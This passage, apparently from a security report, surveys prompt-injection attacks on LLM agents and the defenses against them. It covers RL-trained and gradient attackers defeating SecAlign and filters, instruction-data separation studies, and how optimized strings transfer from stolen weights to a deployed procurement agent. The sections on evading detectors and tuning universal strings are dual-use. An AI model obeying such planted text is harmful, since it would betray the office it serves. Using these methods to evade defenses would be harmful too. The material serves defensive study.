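| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right response to the wrong one | 96% |
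| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several of these defenses had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard injections, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which defense is best.

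Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the outside text must be causing them. Secrecy did little to protect MELON, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time even though the attacker didn't know how the check worked.

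Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON, and 123 against the detectors even in the strictest setting. On a selection of the same scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, it is weak evidence of what a single expert could do. But an intelligence service can employ a team and give it a private copy of the model to work on.

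Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and made little use of them. None of the results in the table comes from one, though they report that a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one of the two jailbreak defenses, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The attacks from San Diego and Imperial College also use gradients, but the San Diego attack gives the search a different loss and the Imperial College attack gives it a better starting point. Both need more than the finished model's outputs, so they are the strongest evidence that a thief could use the weights to do something an ordinary customer can't.

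The search program that reached 96% against Meta SecAlign didn't need that advantage, because it worked only on the text. Nasr and colleagues gave it a large budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, and they did not measure how much effort each one took. They don't count a defense as secure if a cluster of ordinary data-center chips can beat it in a day. These defenses fail that standard. They might still discourage an attacker with little money, but a state that had gone to the trouble of stealing a frontier model would not be short of money.

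### An attacker trained on defended models

Three of SecAlign's designers later helped build RL-Hammer, a program that defeats it. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained RL-Hammer, a language model with eight billion parameters, to write injections. Like AutoInject, it learns by reinforcement from the target's responses alone.

As with AutoInject, almost no attacks worked at first against a defended target. Training the attacker model on an undefended model first didn't help much, because the attacks it learned there failed on stronger models. Wen and colleagues got around this by training it on an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for fooling either. Some of what it learned from the easy target happened to work on the hard one too.

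They tested it on InjecAgent, the simpler benchmark that IterInject also used. The middle column gives the best result among handwritten text, an untrained attacker model and GCG.

| Target model | Best simpler attack | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign, 8 billion parameters | 21% | 98% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
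| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer succeeded at least 80% of the time against every target, but their own figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below 80%. All of these models are now at least a year old.

InjecAgent makes attacks easier because it gives the agent only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when Wen and colleagues gave the agents the same harmful instructions directly, as though the user had written them, GPT-4o carried them out only 63% of the time and Claude 40%. The injections therefore worked about four fifths as often as direct instructions on GPT-4o and about two thirds as often on Claude.

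The training made eight attempts at each of 310 attacker goals in each of 40 rounds, or about 99,000 attempts per target model. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider might notice so many malicious queries and ban the account. They still completed the training on commercial models, so this kind of attack doesn't require a stolen model, although having one would remove the risk of a ban.

### What filters catch and what they cost

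Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defense. A detector is easy to add, doesn't require changes to the model, and blocks some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Most people who plant instructions in web pages probably copy them from somewhere, and a filter can block some of these copied instructions.

Wen and colleagues tested several kinds of injection against four detectors: a perplexity filter, two detectors trained to detect injections, and a language model acting as a judge. The results differed between crude and careful attacks.

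| Injection | Perplexity filter | Llama Prompt Guard | Protect AI | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, with an explicit command | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| GCG | 85% | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| RL-Hammer | 0% | 16% | 17% | 85% |
| RL-Hammer, trained further against the judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of injections each detector caught. The filters did well against GCG's token noise, so an attacker who ran GCG on the stolen weights, the most obvious way to use them, would probably be detected. After the last round of training, the injections evaded all four detectors and still worked 97% of the time, but the target model had no defense of its own.

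A thief who steals the model's weights doesn't also get the office's filter. But anyone can download two of the detectors in these tests, Protect AI's and Meta's, and practice on them, and Google sells Model Armor commercially. Attackers would find it harder to prepare for a filter that an office built itself and kept private, though MELON's result suggests that secrecy may not add much protection. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

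Making a filter stricter produces false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 112 would be real, and the staff who checked them would soon stop taking them seriously. Jia and colleagues expect users to abandon a detector that raises so many false alarms. They also criticize researchers who report only how well a detector ranks malicious texts above harmless ones, because a detector in use needs a cutoff, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that a good cutoff exists.

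### Defenses from 2026

Newer defenses for agents that browse the web have had the same trouble. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses with pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice but led to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a harmful download. The paper used two agents, both running on a small open model from Alibaba. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. In the adaptive version of the attack, a program rewrote each pop-up up to nine times using the defense's feedback, without access to any model's weights.

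The adapted pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time on average across all the defenses. That number is less informative than it seems, because the original pop-ups had already fooled the agents 89% to 92% of the time with no defense at all, and most of the defenses made almost no difference. Only three of them clearly reduced the success of the original pop-ups:

| Defense | Agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
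|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of cautious behavior | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

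DeAction held up best in its second setting, where rewriting the pop-ups barely helped the attacker. But it had already let most of the original pop-ups through, and it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. In an older test, where the pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted, several of the defenses had stopped nearly all of them. This supports the view that filters handle unsophisticated attacks well.

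Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped every attack, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. They appear to have tested it only on the original pages, so it isn't known how well it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

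The failures of StruQ and SecAlign don't show that every kind of training will fail. Both defenses learned from simple, ready-made injections. Nasr and colleagues compare this to the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed as soon as attackers adapted. Classifiers gained meaningful resistance only when researchers generated new attacks throughout the training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they had included. In symbols, the developer tries to solve

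$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the input $x$ that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Chen and colleagues knew about this approach, but it was too slow to use. GCG took more than 30 minutes to attack one example, and training would have required a new attack on every example each time the weights changed. They used ready-made injections as a faster substitute for the worst case.

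OpenAI comes much closer to the full version with GPT-Red, which learns alongside the models it attacks. Such training may partly explain why newer models such as Claude Opus 5 do better in Gray Swan's tests. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 differently from OpenAI's models, and the published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from such training.

They also don't show how well these models would resist the attacks in this section. Gray Swan's figures stop at 15 attempts, compared with RL-Hammer's 99,000, and the attackers didn't have the models' weights. Outside researchers can run the attention and checkpoint attacks only on open models, and have mostly used models with seven or eight billion parameters. A large model with years of additional training might resist these attacks far better. A developer can test this by attacking its own model, but someone who stole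 the weights could run the same test and would keep the result private.

Developers have an advantage over most thieves because they already have the model's checkpoints. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers run the checkpoint attack before releasing a model. The search takes about as many resources as a standard evaluation, and developers can then add the strings they find to the training data. A thief who took only the final weights couldn't run the same search with real checkpoints, so developers have good reason to guard old checkpoints and undefended versions as closely as the models they sell.

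## Can a language model be made to keep instructions and data apart?

Developers can train a model to resist injections, but the model still receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Some researchers think this rules out a complete fix. Others argue that no training can cover every wording an attacker might try, or that an agent can't do its job if it ignores what it reads. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and some don't apply to every agent.

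### How databases solved a similar problem

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the depot's website has a box where a supplier types its name to check on its bid. A carelessly written program pastes the name into an SQL command and sends the command to the database. Someone who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change every record. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old.

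The remedy is a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the supplier's name separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats whatever the supplier typed as a name, and the programmer doesn't have to guess which names are dangerous.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection has no remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers use labels, warnings and training to try to add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. David C therefore thinks they may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. OpenAI said the same month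 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes role labels as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

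The comparison with SQL shows that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't show how often they confuse the two. A model without that boundary might still keep them apart almost all the time.

### How well do models separate the two?

To measure this, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, put the same short request in two different places. Let $g(s,d)$ be the model's response to an instruction $s$ and some data $d$, and let $x$ be an unrelated request, or probe. The separation score is the average difference between the responses when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instruction:

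$$\text{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

A model that simply joined the two parts together would score zero, because it would respond in the same way wherever the probe was.

Nobody can calculate this difference over every possible response, so Zverev and colleagues used probes with one-word answers. In one test, the model has to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what people call a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the response, the model has answered the probe. The practical score takes the probes the model answers when they are in the instruction, and gives the share it doesn't answer when they are in the data. If a model answered 80 probes in the instruction and 60 of those in the data too, it would score 20 out of 80, or 25%.

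They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models. They also looked for the best way to tell each model which part was data, and trained the open models further to ignore probes in that part. The last two columns show how often a model answered a probe placed in the instruction, which is a rough measure of usefulness.

| Model | Separation | Separation with best prompt | Separation after training | Usefulness | Usefulness after training |
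|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 50.0% |

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they are, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. Explaining the arrangement to GPT-4 removed most of the problem and made the model more useful, but GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the tests. Training worked on all the open models, but they then ignored many probes they should have answered.

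Larger models didn't separate instructions from data better than smaller ones from the same family. If anything they did worse, perhaps because they could handle the task and the probe at once. Zverev and colleagues concluded that scaling up was unlikely to solve the problem, but the models they tested are now more than two years old, and the best current ones resist injections far better.

Even at 95.3%, GPT-4 answered roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data. These were harmless questions that nobody had optimized.

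### Covering every wording

An attacker needs only one string that works, so a defender has to stop them all. If training stopped all but one in a billion of the $10^{150}$ strings that 30 tokens allow, $10^{141}$ would still work. An attacker who tried 100,000 strings at random would have only a 0.01% chance of hitting one, but search programs find strings that almost work and improve them. A defense therefore has to make working strings both rare and hard to reach through small improvements.

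Image classifiers learned to resist only the kinds of attack in their training, but researchers could at least define those kinds exactly. A common rule was that the attacker could add a change $\delta$ to the image as long as no pixel changed by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a small change to its pixels, so the right answer stays the same. Pixel values are also ordinary numbers, so a program can use the gradient to find a damaging change much faster than it can with tokens.

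Nobody has a comparable rule for injections. An attacker can write a bid of any length, in any language and with any cover story. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red but can't list everything an adversary might write. The resulting models should resist attacks like GPT-Red's, but their resistance to other kinds is harder to predict.

### When an agent should act on what it reads

Sometimes a legitimate message and an attack contain the same words. The agent should record a withdrawal when a supplier emails the depot to withdraw its bid, but not when the front company sends the same email in a rival's name.

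In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) think this kind of ambiguity will become the main problem. They describe an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the head really did. A defense that stopped the email from influencing the agent at all would also make the agent ignore genuine approvals.

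Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze prompt injection using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, the appropriateness of sharing information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what conditions the sender shares it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same criteria to anything an agent does. An injection misrepresents at least one of these factors. For example, a fake system message misrepresents its sender, and a command to ignore earlier instructions implies an authority that its writer doesn't have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to switch to plausible claims that the agent can't check as models learn to reject these familiar tricks.

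One test used 8,400 business emails in matched pairs. One email in each pair claimed an authority that the user had never given, for example that company rules had already authorized the user's assistant to reply. The other made a neutral request, such as saying that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detectors had little basis for telling the emails apart because they received only the email, not what the user had allowed.

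Language models that saw the user's request also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others, so the false claim made little difference. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. One explanation Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer is that its training suppressed responses to typical injection patterns, which these emails don't contain.

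Neither model sent an email in response to the 4,300 injections written by people in a public contest. But when asked to report suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections, while Meta SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. If the depot's agent ignored an injection without reporting it, the contracting officer wouldn't learn that someone had tried to rig the purchase.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also built an automated attack that changes the apparent context of a request. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks on the same assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time.

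### Arguments that a complete fix is impossible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this to argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack that relies on a false claim without also stopping some legitimate work. If a rule allows an action under some condition, an attacker can claim that the condition holds. If the rule rejects all such claims, it also blocks the true ones.

The argument assumes that the agent can't check a claim before acting on it. Many agents can't, but an office can often change that. The depot could let its agent look up a supplier's registered address, or have someone phone the supplier before the agent records a withdrawal. Other claims are harder to check, such as that an important client is waiting. Human clerks have the same difficulty, and fraudsters exploit it, so the argument doesn't show that agents must be worse than people.

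Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a formal proof. They start from a rule that they think any secure agent should satisfy. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, and let $u$ and $u'$ be two outside texts with the same meaning. $Y$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible actions, and $\Pi$ picks out the ones that matter for security, such as whether to call a tool or refuse a request. The rule is

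$$u\equiv u'\;\Rightarrow\;\Pi\,Y(s,u)=\Pi\,Y(s,u')$$

Adding 30 meaningless tokens to an email shouldn't change whether the agent forwards a file, but with an ordinary model it can if GCG found the tokens.

Pant and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee the rule for a model that meets three conditions:

1. The model processes trusted and untrusted text together.
2. The model has no tamper-proof mechanism that keeps the two apart.
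3. The model's own output decides whether a tool runs.

Their proof starts from the fact that attention mixes outside text into the calculation that produces the model's output. The model would therefore have to recognize which text came from outside. Even the best possible classifier working from the model's internal states would make errors at a rate of

$$P_e=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the states for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The developer then has to rely on training, which covers a limited number of the practically unlimited possible wordings.

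This result is weaker than it sounds. Training on a limited set of examples never guarantees how a learned system will handle others, and many such systems still work well. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, so it isn't enough to establish the proof's conclusion that the rule must fail on some untested wording. When Pant and colleagues tried five well-known kinds of injection on two small open models, both models refused every time.

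The rule also misses much of what makes injections dangerous. A model that obeyed a stranger's order however it was worded would satisfy it. The rule doesn't cover the false claims that worry Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian either, because those claims work through their meaning.

Ordinary language models meet the first condition, and most meet the second. Software can delete fake role markers from incoming text, as it does for StruQ and SecAlign, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat text according to the real ones. The third condition depends on the software around the model. An office can avoid it by having a separate program determine which tool calls may run, which requires no change to the model.

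### Marking data inside the model

Developers could instead try to remove the second condition. Before a model does anything else, it replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" normally gets the same embedding in a user's order as in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave it a different one in each. For tokens that come from data, their method takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

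$$(a,b)\mapsto(-b,a)$$

The rotation keeps all the information in the embedding, and the model can learn to recognize which embeddings have been rotated. The software rotates embeddings based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't write anything that undoes the rotation. Zverev and colleagues trained the models on ordinary tasks, without showing them any attacks.

ASIDE was tested on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Compared with the same models using only markers and written warnings, separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and most measures of usefulness barely changed. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. Results on the harder benchmark varied widely: the rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% on the older Llama 2.

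To confirm that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often.

Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as a kind of separation their proof doesn't cover. But a 36% success rate for injections shows that a model can receive a reliable mark on every data token and still follow some instructions in the data, because it has to learn how to treat what is marked. Someone who stole such a model could run it with the same marks and search for strings that work despite them. The benchmarks used ready-made injections in single exchanges, so they don't show how ASIDE would perform against such a search or in an agent that works through many steps.

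### What happens inside a hijacked model

Even ordinary models seem to register the difference between instructions and data. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small open models, using messages that contained the same command, such as to calculate 24 plus 76. In some messages, the user asked the model to carry out the command. In others, the user asked it to summarize a note that contained the command.

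They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to tell these cases apart. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between formatting and role, so that a classifier relying on quotation marks would fail. The classifier still scored about 0.92 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

The model's internal distinction between instructions and data affects its choices only in some of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Yu and colleagues took two requests that needed different tools and swapped only the part of the internal state that tracks this distinction. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the swap never changed the choice of tool at the layers they tested between 8 and 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22.

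They also tried to stop injections in AgentDojo by editing the model's state as it ran. They compared hijacked runs with runs in which the agent had resisted, and took the average difference as a direction $d$. Whenever the state $h$ went further in that direction than usual, they pushed it back:

$$h\leftarrow h-\lambda\,\max(0,\;h\cdot d-\mu)\,d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average on harmless prompts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push.

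| Test | Attack success without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 96 runs, edit just before the agent acts | 84.4% | 31.3% |
| Qwen, same runs, edit at the injected text | 84.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen, same runs, edit at a random place | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, new Slack attacks | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, new office attacks | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama, adaptive attacks | 26.3% | 27.4% |

The edit cut the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points in the first set of runs, by about 13 points on new attacks and not at all on adaptive ones. A direction learned from one source of text, such as Slack messages, also did little against injections from another. Pushing along the direction that separates instructions from data barely reduced the success of the new Slack attacks, even though the classifier could detect that difference well. Detecting a text's role inside the model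 therefore doesn't give developers a reliable way to control what the model does with the text. Someone with the weights could also calculate the same directions and search for strings that evade the edit.

Attention may partly explain why some injections succeed. Chen and colleagues examined 90 AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3.5-27B in their IterInject paper. In layers 31 to 47, the model gave the planted text much more attention when an attack succeeded than when it failed. IterInject's rewriting tended to increase attention to the planted text in those layers, although the program had access only to the agent's behavior.

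When Chen and colleagues blocked attention to the planted text in those layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks (32%) stopped working. Blocking it in earlier layers stopped four, and in later layers three, a difference that could be due to chance. Strongly reducing the attention instead of blocking it stopped 10 of the 28 (36%). Boosting attention to the planted text changed the agent's behavior in 15 of 32 failed attacks.

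Chen and colleagues suggest a defense that reduces attention to all untrusted text in these layers. Most of the successful attacks still worked even though the experimenters knew exactly which tokens were malicious. An office wouldn't know that, so it would have to reduce attention to the whole email, which the agent needs to read. An attacker with the weights could also counter this defense by searching for strings that raise attention to the planted instruction, as Pandya and colleagues did.

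### When a low rate is enough

None of these arguments sets a minimum success rate for attacks. Measured resistance has improved a great deal. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Other security problems have become manageable without a perfect fix. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain these. They combined several partial defenses, each of which attackers could get around on its own, and together these made attacks much harder.

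A low rate of successful injections may be good enough for an office that faces only occasional, unsophisticated attacks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and each injection has a 0.2% chance of working. The agent would be hijacked about once every 14 years. Most offices would accept that risk for an agent that only sorts mail, but they might not for one that can approve payments. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

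The 14-year figure assumes that attackers send average injections, but an intelligence service with a copy of the model would send only its best one. That injection's chance of success would depend mainly on how closely the depot's agent matched the copy.

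## Would a string perfected on the copy work on the deployed agent?

The front company will submit one bid, and the intelligence service behind the company won't see how the depot's agent handles it. The service has a paragraph that works on the stolen copy in a simulated depot inbox. If the depot still runs the copied model, and the service has guessed what kind of work the agent does, the paragraph should keep much of its effect. If the depot uses another company's model, a string of seemingly random tokens will probably fail, though ordinary office prose may still work. Researchers have tested these differences separately, mostly on small models. No public study has tested the full transfer from a stolen frontier model to a live agent.

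### What can differ when the weights match

Even if the stolen weights match the deployed model's, the service has to guess the rest of what the agent reads, and the depot's software can change or block the paragraph before it reaches the model.

| What may differ | Example at the depot | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and template | The depot tells the agent to ignore what suppliers say about each other | One accidental comparison |
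| Tools | The agent can edit the tracking record but can't send mail | Only together with a change of task |
| User's task | The officer asks about delivery dates instead of prices | Several tests on unseen tasks |
| Text cleaning | Software extracts the text of a PDF and moves the line breaks | Very little |
| Random sampling | The agent acts differently on an identical inbox | Repeated runs of the same injection |
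| Outer filters | A detector removes the technical appendix | Many tests, including adaptive attacks |
| Later training | The supplier updates the model after the theft | A few tests |

The accidental comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who repeated the original gradient attacks on StruQ and SecAlign and got much higher success rates. On the Mistral models, the rate rose from 15% to 88% for StruQ and from 1% to 18% for SecAlign. The original code had optimized each string with one prompt template, the fixed wording and markers around a request, and tested it with another. Yang and colleagues think this mismatch probably made the attacks look weaker than they were. They also trained their own versions of the defended models, so the template may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a thief who guesses the template wrong could lose most of a string's effect. The service could reduce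 that risk by optimizing over many invented system prompts, as it does for user requests.

Text cleaning matters because the search program works with tokens, while an email arrives as characters that the agent's software must split into tokens again. If the new tokens differ from the originals, the model receives a different sequence. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when they converted it to text and back. They also allowed only printable characters, which survive the formats that tools use to return data. These precautions don't cover a program that extracts text from a PDF, which may drop hidden text or add line breaks. Token noise is probably more fragile than prose, since a stray line break can change the tokens around it but rarely changes what a sentence means.

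Because of random sampling, a few successful runs are weak evidence that a string works reliably. A string that worked in all six of Hofer and colleagues' runs could still have a true success rate of only about 60%. Someone with a copy of the model can run each string a thousand times and keep one that almost never fails on the copy.

### When the user asks for something else

To test how well universal strings work on unfamiliar tasks, Hofer and colleagues optimized them on a few tasks from three of AgentDojo's environments (office, banking and Slack) and left the travel agency out of the search. The travel tasks also come with different tools, so they test the strings on new tasks and new tools at the same time.

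On the small Qwen model, the fluent injections from Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) worked almost as well on the travel agency tasks as on the practice tasks. GCG's nonsensical token strings lost more of their effect. Hofer and colleagues think TAP's injections carried over because an order from a fake administrator makes sense whether the agent is booking a flight or paying a bill.

On GPT-5, TAP's universal injections worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks from the three practice workplaces as on the practice tasks, but they never worked at the travel agency. The 4.7% average reported earlier includes those failures, so the rate in the three practice workplaces was about 6.3%. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search had adapted to the practice workplaces rather than to particular tasks. But this result comes from only four universal texts, and the travel tasks may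 simply be harder to hijack on GPT-5.

If they are right, knowing what kind of work the agent does is more important to the service than knowing the officer's exact question. A call for bids reveals much about that work. An adversary attacking an agent on a classified network would have less information.

The universal string that Yang and colleagues found for the SecAlign version of Llama-3 also worked less often when the kind of task changed. In their simpler test, which involved no tools, its success rate fell from 75.3% on unseen tasks from the practice collection to 40.0% on 500 tasks from a different collection. Strings for two other defended models worked almost as well on the second collection as on the first.

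They also found that longer strings carried over less well. All of these strings worked on all ten practice tasks:

| Length of the string | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 75.3% |
| 25 tokens | 64.1% |
| 30 tokens | 45.5% |

Extra tokens helped in the San Diego group's tests, where each string had to work on only one task. In a universal search, extra tokens seem to make the string fit the practice tasks too closely, so perfect results on those tasks don't reliably predict how it will do on the depot's agent. The service can guard against this by keeping some imitation requests out of the search and choosing the string that does best on them, which takes little extra work on a private copy.

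### From one model to another

The service may have stolen a different model from the one the agent runs on. GenAI.mil alone offers models from three companies, and an outsider may not know which model a given office has chosen. Hofer and colleagues tested whether strings carry over between models by taking GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and trying them unchanged on seven others.

| Target model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
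|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The success rates in the first row are higher than those given earlier because this test used only strings that had already worked at least once. Within the Qwen family, the strings kept a good part of their effect even on a model almost 60 times as large. Universal strings lost less than single-task ones, perhaps because a string that works in many contexts depends less on the details of any one. Outside the family, the strings nearly always failed. Hofer and colleagues optimized on only one source model, and they note that using several at once might produce strings that carry over better.

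Yang and colleagues found the same pattern among defended models. Their universal string for the SecAlign version of Llama-3 worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta built from the slightly newer Llama-3.1 with an updated version of the defense. Strings from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. Five more search steps using Meta-SecAlign-8B's weights raised the Llama-3 string's success rate on unseen tasks to 78.3%. A GCG search that didn't start from that string found no working string in 5,000 steps. So a thief with a closely related model could develop a string that often works on the deployed agent, and would need only brief access to the deployed model's weights to improve it.

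Transfer also depends on how robust the original target was. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the winning attacks from their public contest, those that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Hofer and colleagues note that 95 of the contest's successful attacks on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. People wrote those attacks, so readable text can also fail to transfer.

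### Why prose may carry over better than token noise

GCG chooses tokens for their effect on one set of weights. A fragment that happens to push Qwen toward its email tool has no particular meaning, so it has little reason to push GPT-5 the same way. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so another model may not receive the sequence that the search optimized. But capable models all interpret a sentence about payment instructions in roughly the same way, because they learned from similar text and were all trained to be helpful. An injection that relies on this shared interpretation has a better chance of working on a model its author has never tried.

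Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) found some support for this in *Neural Exec*. They optimized short strings that make a model carry out whatever instruction the attacker attaches to them. A string optimized from scratch worked very well on the model used in the search, but it did worse than the best handwritten text on two of three other open models. A string optimized from a handwritten one worked slightly less well on the original model but far better on the others, presumably because it kept some of the handwritten string's meaning.

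*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) provides a counterexample. It describes a search for strings that people can't read but that make a model respond as it would to a normal prompt. Of 100 such strings optimized on the small open model Vicuna, more than half got the highest rating for faithfulness on every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku. Unreadable text can therefore keep its meaning across model families. But these strings were the user's own prompt rather than injections, so they didn't compete with another instruction, and no developer had trained the models to ignore them.

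### Attacks that carry over between families

Two papers from 2026 report much better transfer between model families than Hofer and colleagues found. In both, a method for writing injections transfers, and the program still writes a new text for each case.

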